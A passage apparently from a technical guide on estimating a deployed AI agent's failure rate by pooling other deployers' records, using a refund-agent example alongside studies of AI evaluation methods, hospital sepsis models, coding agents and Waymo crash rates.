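Partial pooling also makes the estimate less sensitive to a single failure. If the next refund review found one failure among the company's 50, its own failure rate would go from 0% to 2%, while the pooled estimate would go from 1.3% to 2.0%. Pooling barely changes the estimates for deployers with long records. The retailer with 41 failures, for example, would have a pooled estimate of 43/1,100, or 3.9%.

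Outside evidence can either reduce or increase the number of clean trials a deployer needs to reach a low bound. To get the upper bound below 3%, the refund company needs 58 clean refunds with this prior and 99 without it. To get it below 1%, the company needs 374 with the prior and 299 without it. Most of the other retailers had failure rates of 1% or more, so the company needs more evidence to show that it is an exception. A company that used its peers' records only when they were favorable would bias its own estimate.

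The posterior also gives predictions about future work. The chance that the next 100 refunds all go through correctly is the average of (1 − p)^100 over the posterior, which is about 36%. Treating the 1.3% estimate as certain would give 26%. The posterior average is higher because the true rate may be well below 1.3%, in which case 100 correct refunds in a row are quite likely.

### Why five deployers are too few to settle s

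The estimate of s is uncertain because it depends on how much only five numbers vary. Without the retailer that had 41 failures, the average would fall from 2% to about 1.5% and s would rise from 98 to about 157. A more formal calculation, based on how probable the five counts are under each value of s, gives a 95% range of roughly 25 to 400. The values of 20 and 500 in the table lie just outside this range, and the counts are more than ten times as probable with an s of 100 as with either.

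With fewer deployers or shorter records, the subtraction can give a negative estimate of the variance between deployers, because the failure rates may happen to vary less than chance alone would predict. The usual fix is to set the estimate to zero, which turns partial pooling into complete pooling when the company knows least about how deployers differ.

When s is 20, the company trusts its own clean record more, and the estimate falls to 0.6%. When s is 500, it trusts the group more, and the estimate rises to 1.8%. Lowering s from 100 to 20 also lowers the upper bound, to 2.4%. This is counterintuitive, because the company is borrowing less from the other deployers, and the bound without any borrowing is 5.8%.

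This happens because failure rates can average 2% and vary very widely only if many deployments almost never fail and a few fail often. Under the prior with an s of 20, about 23% of deployments have failure rates below 1 in 1,000, compared with only about 0.5% when s is 100. After 50 clean refunds, a company that starts with the first prior will conclude that it is probably one of the nearly perfect deployments. A small s is therefore not a cautious choice for a company with a clean record. Such a company should try several values of s and look at the highest bound.

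A full Bayesian fit also treats μ and s as unknown and gives each a prior. It uses the deployers' records to calculate how plausible each combination of values is, then averages the refund company's posterior over all the combinations, weighted by plausibility. Software does this by randomly drawing several thousand plausible combinations. If the priors are vague, spread evenly over the logarithms of μ and s, the refund company's upper bound is still a little over 3%, because the combinations that raise the bound nearly cancel out those that lower it. With only two or three other deployers, the result would depend much more on which vague prior the company chose.

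### Adding the agent's version and the type of task

The five retailers were conveniently alike. Real records will cover several versions of an agent and several types of task, and splitting them into separate groups would leave most groups nearly empty. A logistic model keeps the records together and estimates an effect for each factor:

log(p/(1 − p)) = average + deployer effect + version effect + task-type effect

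The left side is the logarithm of the odds of failure. Using log-odds keeps every predicted failure rate between 0 and 1 and makes each effect multiply the odds. Suppose a typical deployer's failure rate is 2% on ordinary returns with the old version. A task-type effect of +1.4 for disputed returns multiplies the odds by about four and raises the rate to 7.6%. A version effect of −0.7 for the new version roughly halves the odds and lowers the rate on ordinary returns to 1.0%. The model then predicts 3.9% for disputed returns on the new version, even if nobody has tried that combination.

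Each deployer's effect comes from a normal distribution centered on zero, whose standard deviation has the same role as s did before. The smaller it is, the more strongly the model pulls deployers' estimates towards the average. For the five retailers, it is about 0.9, so a deployer one standard deviation worse than average has about two and a half times the average deployer's odds of failure. Task types can have their own distribution, and so can versions if there are enough of them.

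Adding the effects together assumes that the new version helps equally with every type of task, but an update could fix arithmetic errors on ordinary returns and do nothing for disputed ones. The model can include a separate effect for each combination of version and task type if data on those combinations are available.

The records also have to include retailers that ran both the old version and the new one. If two retailers ran only the old version and three ran only the new one, a lower failure rate among the three could come from the version or from the retailers, and the refund company could not tell which. One retailer that ran both versions on similar refunds would help more than several more that ran only one. The refund company should therefore ask for records from deployers that recently upgraded and kept separate counts from before and after.

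### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute has applied logistic models of this kind to AI evaluations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and provides software for it. It groups questions by benchmark rather than by company, and groups benchmarks into domains such as coding and reasoning. Each benchmark's estimate is pulled towards the estimate for its domain, and each domain's estimate towards the AI model's overall level, so a poor score on one coding benchmark slightly lowers the estimate for another.

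In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, with 95% intervals only a few points wide. Pooling all the questions would give an overall accuracy of about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. HiBayES puts the overall figure midway between the two domains, which is a fairer summary of them. But a deployer whose agent spends nine-tenths of its time coding would need the two domain estimates weighted by its own task mix.

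A second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. Conventional tests and HiBayES both find GPT-4o better on DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. This agreement is expected because the benchmarks had between 257 and 3,498 questions each. With that much data in every group, credibility weights are close to 1, so each group's estimate borrows little from the others.

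The third example is closer to agents. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on GAIA's 165 general-assistant tasks, with about ten attempts per task at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, the models either succeeded at every attempt or failed at every attempt. A plain binomial model fits such results badly because it gives tasks in the same category similar success rates, so the team gave each task its own rate, drawn from a Beta distribution. Refunds could have the same problem, for example if an agent always mishandles gift cards.

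A company that adopts the software should first check the software's priors. In the first two examples, the priors on the standard deviations between domains and between benchmarks put 95% of the probability below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, whereas the standard deviation between the refund deployers is about 0.9. The team calls its priors mildly informative, and its large data sets could override them. With only a handful of deployers and few failures, the same priors would pull every deployer's estimate too close to the average, so a retailer with an unusually unreliable deployment would get a failure rate estimate that was too low.

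*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, an ICML 2026 paper, compares how hierarchical models, ordinary confidence intervals and two versions of the bootstrap perform when data are scarce. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. On an agentic benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because an estimate that relies heavily on its prior will also change little when data are removed, even if the prior is wrong.

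### HIP-LLM

HIP-LLM, the method in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), uses the Beta model and represents uncertainty about the prior more explicitly. It gives task types within a domain a shared Beta distribution, whose average and strength correspond to μ and s but describe successes instead of failures. It then weights the task types by how often users bring them. On two reading benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 91% and 55%, so its combined success rate would be about 87% for users who mostly bring the first kind of task and 59% for users who mostly bring the second.

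An ordinary Bayesian fit needs one prior for the average, μ, and one for the strength, s, and two reasonable analysts may choose different priors. HIP-LLM's main addition is to use a set of priors instead. The analyst gives ranges for the numbers that define the priors, and the method runs the calculation for many combinations within those ranges and reports the lowest and highest results. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found that changing the prior for μ moved the estimates up or down, while changing the prior for s mainly changed the width of the reported range.

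The refund company can do a simple version of this by hand. The five retailers' average of 2% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so μ could plausibly be from 1% to 3%. If the company allows any μ in that range and any s from 20 to 500, its estimated failure rate runs from 0.3% to 2.7%, and the highest upper bound is 4.2%. The full Bayesian fit gave a little over 3% because it averages over the possibilities, whereas 4.2% is the worst case across the set of priors. The 4.2% figure is safer for a company that has to defend its choice of prior to an auditor.

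Choosing the ranges takes care. In one example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues translate a belief that a model succeeds on 80% to 90% of tasks into ranges for the two numbers that define the average's prior, but some combinations within those ranges give an average of only 67%. The ranges in their experiments are also unsuitable for rare failures, because even the most optimistic combination starts from an average failure rate of about 8%. For an agent that fails on 2% of refunds, the company would need to set its own ranges.

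To compare methods, the team simulated data from a system with a known success rate of 58.6%. The system had two domains, each with two task types, and the smaller data set contained between 100 and 1,000 tasks of each type. The methods were HIP-LLM, HiBayES, and two versions of a Beta model that estimated each task type separately, one with a flat prior and one with a prior centered on the truth. With the correct task mix, the errors in percentage points were:

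| Method | Error, smaller data set |
|---|---|
| No pooling, flat prior | 0.78 |
| No pooling, prior centered on the truth | 0.64 |
| HiBayES | 1.10 |
| HIP-LLM | 0.44 to 1.22, depending on the prior |

HiBayES also did slightly worse than no pooling with a flat prior when the task mix was wrong. This is weak evidence against assuming that partial pooling always helps, because the gap is a third of a percentage point and the 90% intervals are about five and a half points wide. In the data set with ten times as many tasks, all four methods had larger errors with the correct task mix than with weights based on the size of each data set. That would be odd if the errors reflected the quality of the methods rather than chance.

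The simulation was also a poor setting for partial pooling. Every task type had at least 100 tasks, and each domain had only two task types to show how much task types differed. The team scored the methods on the system's overall success rate, but partial pooling should help most in estimating the rate for a single small group, which is what the refund company wants to know. A more useful test would simulate many sets of deployers, give one deployer in each set 50 tasks, and check how close each method's estimate came to that deployer's true rate.

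HIP-LLM's results for the larger data set contain an error. In two of the three scenarios, the reported medians fall outside their 90% intervals, but a median must lie inside such an interval. Those results are best ignored until corrected. HIP-LLM also describes HiBayES as using non-informative priors, which seems inconsistent with the tight priors in HiBayES's published examples.

HIP-LLM assumes that each task starts afresh and excludes agents whose tasks affect one another through memory or tools. A refund agent that opens a new session for each customer may nearly meet that condition. An agent that remembers earlier cases could repeat the same mistake many times, and the model would treat the repeats as independent failures.

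*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) extends HIP-LLM to systems that combine several agents. Its test case is an agent that reads official web pages and lists the hazard statements for a chemical. Three models each ran ten times on nine chemicals. None failed on chemicals with a single hazard statement, but the highest estimates of their failure rates on those chemicals were 7.6% for GPT-5-mini, 11.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13.7% for a small Qwen model. The order matches their results on chemicals with several statements, where they failed 0 of 70, 7 of 69 and 30 of 70 runs. Failures on the harder task raised a model's estimate on the easier one, just as other deployers' failures raise the refund company's.

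Those figures treat every run as a separate test, although each model was tested on only two chemicals with a single statement and seven with more than one. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, counting each chemical once. The highest estimate of GPT-5-mini's overall failure rate rose from 3.6% to 33.5%, although the model had not failed in any run.

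## Checking how far other deployments resemble one's own

Partial pooling assumes that deployments are exchangeable. The refund company has to check this itself, because an estimate that uses data from retailers with much easier refunds looks just as precise as one that uses data from similar retailers.

A company can pool evidence from deployments with a known difference that affects the failure rate if it adjusts for that difference, but ignoring it breaks exchangeability. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) covers about a hundred models of hard drive, whose failure rates differ more than tenfold. The analysis first predicts each model's rate from what is known before any drive fails, such as its manufacturer, capacity and year of introduction. It then estimates how much models with the same attributes still differ, and treats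 those remaining differences as exchangeable. Partial pooling forecast years left out of the fitting far better than a single rate for all drives did. The refund company could adjust for its task mix, tools and policies in the same way.

### Why the same agent fails at different rates

A refund agent relies on a retailer's order records, refund policy and payment tools. It may fail more often at one retailer than at another because more customers dispute their returns, the order records are incomplete, or the policy has more exceptions. Staff can also make the agent's job easier, for example by adding notes to unusual orders. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, make the same argument about software that reads scans. They list scanner hardware, imaging protocols, disease prevalence, reporting conventions and workflow among the local causes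 of different results, and propose that each hospital keep a profile of how its AI tools perform under its own conditions. Their article is an opinion piece, but a sepsis study in four US health systems supports their argument.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 227,091 hospital visits. The model, which isn't an agent, scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes, and a high score triggers an alert. The study used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the model ranks patients. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's alert threshold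 so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits without sepsis that trigger an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alerted visits that involve sepsis (predictive value) | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
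| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

These differences are large for one product, and they remained even though every site had tuned the model on its own past patients before using it. One site's settings, like its failure rates, may not apply at another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

The ranking of the sites also depends on the measure. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon or Emory, mainly because sepsis was rare there. If MetroHealth had kept its error rates but had Oregon's rate of sepsis, about half of its alerts would have been correct instead of 20%. Sepsis rates don't explain all the differences between sites, though, because the same change at Michigan would raise the share of correct alerts only to about 19%, still below Oregon's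 26%.

Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons. The model did better where more sepsis began in the emergency department, which accounted for 39% of cases at Michigan and 72% at Emory. It did worse at the two sites made up only of specialist referral centers, whose patients have more complicated conditions. The model also needs a blood count to score patients reliably in their first hour. The study therefore excluded sepsis patients who met the criteria in that hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of sepsis patients at Michigan and 10% at Emory. The model's usefulness at a hospital thus depends partly on how quickly the hospital runs blood tests, which nobody could learn by examining the model alone.

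### Evidence from language models and coding agents

Evidence on language models is more scattered, and little of it follows one agent across several companies using the same definition of failure. The closest comparison comes from hospitals. *Automated Identification of Complex Percutaneous Coronary Intervention from Cardiac Catheterization Reports* tested language models on reports from three sites. Llama 3 70B was right on 95.5% to 100% of reports, depending on the site, when identifying whether doctors had performed a procedure to open a blocked heart artery. It was right on only 75.6% to 88.2% when identifying whether the procedure was complex, so its failure rate on that task was about twice as high at the worst site as at the best.

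Weaker models varied much more between sites. On the easier task, BioMistral-7B was right 38% of the time at one site and 78% at another, while Meditron-7B was right 60% of the time at the first and 21% at the second. Either hospital would have picked the worse model if it had relied on the other hospital's results.

A local record system can also determine whether a language model is worth using. In *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, a language-model system beat conventional software at one medical center in predicting which patients would return to the emergency department and need admission. At the other center, it only matched the conventional software. The researchers attribute this difference to the second center's structured data, which already contained more of the useful information.

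For agents, the tools and the scaffold also matter. The scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools, tracks its progress and turns its output into actions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 30,000 benchmark runs to see whether models keep the same ranking when the scaffold changes. On a scale where 1 means the ranking stays the same, their estimates ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on a scientific programming one. These estimates are uncertain because most benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, and the lowest could be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.58. The rankings of specific model-scaffold combinations were very reliable, at 0.94 or more on every benchmark.

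Hardy and colleagues studied rankings rather than failure rates, but their results help in deciding which agents count as the same. Another retailer's record is directly relevant if it bought the refund agent from the same provider, but describes only a related agent if the retailer built its own around the same model. More tasks from that retailer wouldn't remove the difference between the agents. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of extra tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10.

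Coding agents provide the largest comparison between deployments, because they work in thousands of public software projects. An agent proposes a change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers accept or reject it. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) compared 10,623 pull requests from agents with 36,102 from people in the same 280 projects. Differences between projects accounted for 27% of the variation in whether agents' pull requests were rejected, compared with 13% for pull requests from people. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation between projects was about 1.1 for agents and 0.7 for people. The five refund retailers have a standard deviation of about 0.9, so their spread is realistic by this standard.

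Russo could explain only part of the spread. In a larger sample of agents' pull requests, adjusting for the type and size of the change, the agent, and the project's popularity, language and activity removed between 27% and 45% of the variance between projects, depending on the outcome. A company that adjusts for every difference it can measure should therefore expect much of the variation to remain. Some of Russo's gap between agents and people may be due to which agent each project used, because most projects used only one and the comparison with people did not adjust for this. The data end in July 2025, so they cover older agents.

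Reviewers may also reject work that is correct. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 changes that agents proposed to make software run faster. Acceptance rose from 33% in projects that had accepted few other pull requests from agents to 84% in those that had accepted most of them. Of the 30 accepted changes that the researchers re-ran, 18 worked as claimed, while nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Of the 23 rejected changes that they re-ran, six worked as claimed. Part of the variation between projects therefore reflects how maintainers judge agents' work. Before looking for causes of a high or low rate, the refund company should check that it is comparing the agent's errors rather than the strictness of other retailers' reviewers.

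### Adjusting for the mix of tasks

The cheapest check is to recalculate other deployers' failure rates for the company's own mix of tasks. If w is the share of each type of task and p the failure rate on it, the overall rate is

r = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Suppose an agent fails on 0.5% of simple refunds and 8% of complex ones. One retailer has 90% simple refunds and another has 50%:

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.25%

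0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 8% = 4.25%

The second retailer's failure rate is 3.4 times as high only because of its mix. If the refund company has an even mix and the first retailer reports its rates by type, the company should start from 4.25% rather than 1.25%.

This adjustment makes the estimate less precise when the company needs many tasks of a type that is rare in the other record. Suppose the first retailer's record covers 2,000 refunds, with nine failures among 1,800 simple ones and 16 among 200 complex ones. The 200 complex refunds then get half the weight in the refund company's estimate. The 95% range for its overall rate is about 2.5% to 6.5%, much wider than one would expect from a record of 2,000 tasks.

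A new deployer may also be unsure of its own mix of tasks. If five of the refund company's 50 refunds were complex, the obvious estimate of their share is 10%. Tunctürk and colleagues fix only the total weight of the prior for the mix and let that weight fall on any type of task, which avoids committing to one prior. With a weight of two tasks, the share of complex refunds is between 9.6% and 13.5%, and the failure rate is between 1.2% and 1.5%. These ranges cover only uncertainty about the choice of prior. With only 50 refunds, chance alone leaves the share anywhere from about 3% to 22%, and the failure rate from about 0.75% to 2.1%.

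The company must also be able to sort tasks before it knows how they turn out. Tunctürk and colleagues divided chemicals by their number of hazard statements, which is part of the answer the agent has to find. They note that a deployer would need something it can see in advance, such as the size of the molecule. A company handling refunds could use "the customer disputes the charge" as a category, but not "the refund turned out to be complicated", because it would learn that only afterward.

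Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, show how much the weights can matter. They had Claude models use medical records to answer up to 232 questions about each of 25 heart patients. Before seeing any results, specialists certified in extracting data from such records sorted the questions into six types by how much judgment each required. Accuracy fell from 96% on the simplest type to 62% on questions about when something happened, although only four questions of that type had enough answers to be included. Overall accuracy was 89.6% when every answer counted equally and 84.0% when every question did. The first figure is higher because easy questions applied to more patients.

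Their results also show the limits of sorting by type. On yes-or-no questions about a patient's history, the models were always right about diabetes and high blood pressure but right only 68% of the time about past heart attacks. Two hospitals with the same share of yes-or-no questions could get different failure rates if one asked about heart attacks more often. Princeton University's reliability project similarly found, at a larger scale, that an agent that is reliable at open-ended reasoning may struggle with structured customer service. Reweighting works only if the failure rate within each type is about the same everywhere, which the company can test.

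### Testing whether the rates are equal

A chi-square test compares each deployer's failures with the number it would have if all deployers shared one failure rate. With yᵢ failures in nᵢ tasks and an overall rate of p̄, the statistic is

χ² = Σ (yᵢ − nᵢp̄)² / [nᵢp̄(1 − p̄)]

The five retailers had 4, 10, 17, 28 and 41 failures in 1,000 refunds each. At a shared rate of 2%, the expected count for each would be 20. The squared differences from 20 add up to 870. Dividing by 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 19.6, gives a chi-square of 44. The test has 4 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of deployers. If the true rates were equal, the statistic would average 4 and exceed 9.5 about 5% of the time. The chance of reaching 44 would be about five in a billion, so the refund company can rule out complete pooling.

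The company should then run the test separately for each type of task. If the retailers' overall rates differ but their rates are similar on disputed returns and similar on ordinary ones, the task mix explains the gap and reweighting will correct for it. If they still differ on disputed returns, something other than the task mix is contributing, and the spread between deployers has to account for it.

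A result below the threshold doesn't show that the rates are equal. If the same five retailers had reviewed only 50 refunds each, with the same true rates of 0.4% to 4.1%, the test would detect the difference only about one time in five. With very long records, the test can detect differences too small to change any decision about autonomy, such as failure rates of 2.00% and 2.05% at two retailers with a million refunds each. The test is useful for rejecting complete pooling, but the estimated spread is a better guide to how much weight to give the other records.

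### Predicting each deployer from the others

A more demanding check is to set aside one deployer's record, predict its failures from the other deployers' records, and compare the prediction with what happened. Repeating this for every deployer shows whether the method works for a newcomer like the refund company.

The method works passably for the five retailers. If the company leaves out the retailer with 41 failures and fits the Beta model to the other four, the chance of 41 or more failures in 1,000 refunds is about one in 40. Leaving out the retailer with four failures gives a similar chance of four or fewer. Both counts are at the edge of a 95% range, and the other three are well inside. Under complete pooling, 41 failures would be all but impossible given the other four retailers' record.

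Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on real data in *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs*. They tested AI models that describe X-rays on images from two American institutions and one Spanish one. Each institution in turn was treated as the newcomer, with 25 to 200 labeled results of its own. Several methods used these and the other institutions' results to estimate how often the AI would agree with the newcomer's labels. The researchers scored the estimates by average squared error (the Brier score), where lower is better. A Beta model that used the other institutions' results as well scored 0.0853, and a model that used only the newcomer's labels scored 0.0855. Each had the lower score in about half the settings.

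This is a disappointing result for partial pooling, but the test was hard because the three institutions were very different. One treated intensive-care patients, and some findings appeared in most of its labeled scans, while at the other two no finding appeared in more than 10%. Each institution's labels also came from different software, so some of the differences may lie in the labels and not in the AI. The Beta model's estimate of the spread included chance variation, which made it borrow less than it could have. A group of similar retailers should gain more from pooling. Still, the study shows that outside records don't always help, even when they are hundreds of times longer than the local one.

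Yu and colleagues also found that uncertainty ranges meant to contain the newcomer's later results 95% of the time contained them 87% of the time, and less often at the hardest institution. An upper bound that is too low does the most harm at a deployment that is worse than the rest. With only five retailers, the refund company can't measure coverage well, but it can see which retailers' results fall outside their ranges and look for what those retailers have in common.

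### When local results contradict the prior

Once the company has some results of its own, it can check how likely they would be if the prior were right. Under the Beta(2, 98) prior from the five retailers, the chance of no failures in 50 refunds is 44%, so the company's clean record is consistent with theirs. The chance of six or more failures is only 0.6%, so six failures would suggest that the company's deployment isn't like the other five.

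Ordinary partial pooling handles such a conflict badly. After six failures in 50 tasks, the company's own failure rate is 12%, but the pooled estimate is only 5.3%, because the prior counts as 100 tasks however badly it fits. One solution is a robust mixture prior, which has less influence when it conflicts with the local results. The company could give 90% of the weight to the retailers' prior and 10% to a flat prior that treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Bayes' rule then shifts weight towards whichever prior predicted the local results better.

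| Failures in 50 refunds | Chance of that many or more under the retailers' prior | Own rate | Ordinary partial pooling | Prior that gives way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 26% | 4% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 12% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| 10 | Below 0.01% | 20% | 8.0% | 20.8% |

After six failures, the belief in the retailers' prior falls from 90% to 64%. After ten, it falls to about 2%, and the company is effectively using its own record. The estimate is then slightly above 20% because the flat prior includes very high failure rates. When there is no conflict, this protection has almost no effect. With 50 clean refunds, the upper bound rises only from 3.1% to 3.2%. The 10% is a judgment, and a company with more doubts about the other retailers should choose a higher figure.

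Local results can correct a poorly matched prior only if they visibly conflict with it, and in a short record they often don't. If the agent actually failed on 5% of the company's refunds, two and a half times the retailers' average, only about 4% of 50-refund runs would contain six or more failures. The company should therefore compare task mixes, tools and policies first, rather than rely on its own results to show a mismatch.

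Too few failures can also be a sign of conflict. Under the retailers' prior, the chance of 500 refunds in a row without a failure is 2.7%. The company may have an easier mix of refunds or better records than the others, but it should also check whether its reviewers are missing errors.

### Waymo's crashes in four cities

Data on self-driving cars from several places show how these methods work in practice. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) examines how an insurer could estimate the crash rate of Waymo's driverless taxis in a city where the taxis have little or no record. It uses 648 crashes that Waymo reported to the US road safety regulator between June 2025 and April 2026, over about 116 million miles.

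| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Credibility weight | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |
| All four | 648 | 116.0 | 5.6 | | |

These rates count every reported crash, regardless of who was at fault. Jang notes that there are about 0.43 insurance claims against Waymo per million miles. Defining failure as a claim rather than a crash therefore changes the rate more than tenfold, which is a larger difference than the 3.5-fold difference between cities.

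Chance can't explain the differences between the cities' crash rates (a test for equal rates gives a chi-square of about 114 on 3 degrees of freedom), but errors in the mileage figures might explain some of them. Jang divided the 116 million miles among the cities according to their shares of the cumulative miles Waymo publishes. This probably gives too many miles to Phoenix, where Waymo has run driverless taxis for years, and too few to Austin, where public service began in 2025. If Austin's real share of the recent miles was 12% and not 6.3%, its crash rate was 5.3 per million miles, close to the average, and the mileage error made it look unusually high.

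The credibility weights come from the Bühlmann–Straub formula and imply that a city needs about 56 million miles before its own record counts for half of its estimate. That seems high, given how much crash rates differ between the cities and how many crashes each has had. If crashes within a city varied only by chance, the weights would run from about 0.91 in Austin to 0.98 in Phoenix. Jang instead estimated the variation within cities from separate figures for each software version and quarter, and the low weights imply that these figures varied far more than chance would predict. Real changes over time would justify the low weights, because a city's past would then be a weaker guide to its future. But Waymo doesn't publish mileage by software version, so some of the variation may come from how the analysis divided the miles.

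Jang then left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. The score was the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual number of crashes. Scores closer to zero are better. Across the four cities, a single pooled rate scored a total of −133 and partial pooling scored −28. Phoenix accounts for about three-quarters of the difference. The other three cities' combined rate predicts about 345 crashes there, but Waymo had 134. Partial pooling did better because it expects cities to differ and so makes wider forecasts.

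Jang describes this as a win over "no pooling", but the losing model used complete pooling, which gives every city the same rate. A model with no pooling can't predict anything about a city without a record. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against using a single rate, but it doesn't show how much other cities' records add once a city has its own.

The study's main proposal was that a new city should borrow more evidence from cities similar to it. To measure similarity, Jang divided seven cities into 5,239 small areas and described each by its roads, population, land use and past fatal crashes. A neural network then learned to place areas close together if human drivers crashed at similar rates there. Averaging over the areas gave a similarity score for each pair of cities, such as 0.87 for Boston and San Francisco. The model used these scores to set how much a new city borrowed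 from each of the others.

This didn't improve the forecasts. The learned similarity scored −30.2, compared with −28.2 for simple partial pooling, and the ranking of the partial-pooling models changed when Jang re-ran the analysis with different random numbers. Four cities are too few to decide the question. In simulations where the learned similarity was correct by design, a test like this needed about twelve cities to favor it over a simpler measure 80% of the time. Real similarity scores will be less accurate, so twelve is probably too low. A company with records from five retailers can't tell whether an elaborate similarity score is working. It would do better to adjust for one or two known differences, such as task mix, and treat the retailers as otherwise exchangeable.

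Jang's forecasts for three new cities look wrong. The medians are 0.68 crashes per million miles for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston. The four existing cities averaged 5.6, and even Phoenix had 2.9. Nothing in the method explains why all three new cities should be so much safer.

A missing term probably explains why the forecasts for new cities are so low. In the fitted model, the logarithm of the crash rate is the sum of an average, the effects of roads and weather, a city effect, a software-version effect, and an adjustment for each combination of city and version. The published formula for a new city omits the version effect. About 99% of the crashes involved one version, whose effect is 1.81. Because the effects add on the logarithmic scale, omitting it divides the forecast by e^1.81, or about 6.1. Restoring it gives roughly 4.2 crashes per million miles for Miami, 6.0 for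 Denver and 7.2 for Boston, in line with the existing cities. The published formula would also give an average existing city only about one crash per million miles. The size of the error closely fits this explanation, but only a corrected run could confirm it.

An insurer needs a price for the software version that will be on the road. The low forecasts arguably apply to an average version, since the other two versions have negative effects, but those two account for very few crashes over an unknown number of miles.

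The omission also distorts how the forecasts respond to new evidence. Jang shows how each would change after a first million miles with no crashes, one crash or three, and treats three as a bad outcome. At the existing cities' average rate, three or fewer crashes in a million miles would happen only about 19% of the time, so three would be a fairly good result. An insurer using these forecasts would raise its estimate after better-than-average results.

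The refund company can catch this kind of error by running its forecasting formula on a retailer whose failure rate it already knows. If the formula predicts 0.3% for a typical retailer when the five average 2%, the formula is missing something.

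## Rare severe failures and changed agents

Most of the failures counted so far were small, such as refunds of the wrong amount. The refund company would worry much more about a severe failure, such as the agent sending $20,000 to a stranger. Suppose neither it nor the five retailers have seen one in their combined 5,050 refunds. All six counts are then zero and show no spread between deployers, so the company can't estimate s from them, and partial pooling is weakest for severe failures.

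Even if the six deployments were treated as identical, the estimated rate of severe failures would still depend on the prior, because none were observed. Each prior in effect adds imaginary failures to the data. A flat prior adds one and gives an estimate of 1 in 5,052. The Jeffreys prior, another standard default, adds half a failure and gives 1 in 10,102. A prior that adds a tenth of a failure gives about 1 in 50,500. All three are arguably neutral. For ordinary failures, of which there were 100, they all give 2.0%.

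*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much the shape of a prior can matter. An assessor with a flat prior needs to see 4,602 requests without a failure to claim a 99% chance that software will handle its next 46 correctly. Many other priors put the same probability as the flat prior on each of three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between that and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The least favorable of these priors requires 46,861 requests without a failure.

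### Assuming only what one can defend

The larger number comes from conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, considers every prior that fits them, and reports the worst conclusion any of those priors would give. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) lists suitable beliefs that an assessor might be able to defend, such as a limit on the average failure rate or some probability that the system has no faults.

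Suppose the refund company's tests make it 80% confident that the agent's severe failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 (ε). It wants to know how confident it can be, after n clean refunds, that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 (p). The worst prior puts the 80% exactly at ε, the highest rate the belief allows, so that a clean record favors it as little as possible. It puts the other 20% just above p, where the rate is unacceptable but a clean record counts against it as little as possible. Bayes' rule then gives

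confidence = 0.8(1 − ε)^n / [0.8(1 − ε)^n + 0.2(1 − p)^n]

After 50 clean refunds, the confidence is 80.7%, barely above where it started. Reaching 95% takes about 1,730 clean refunds.

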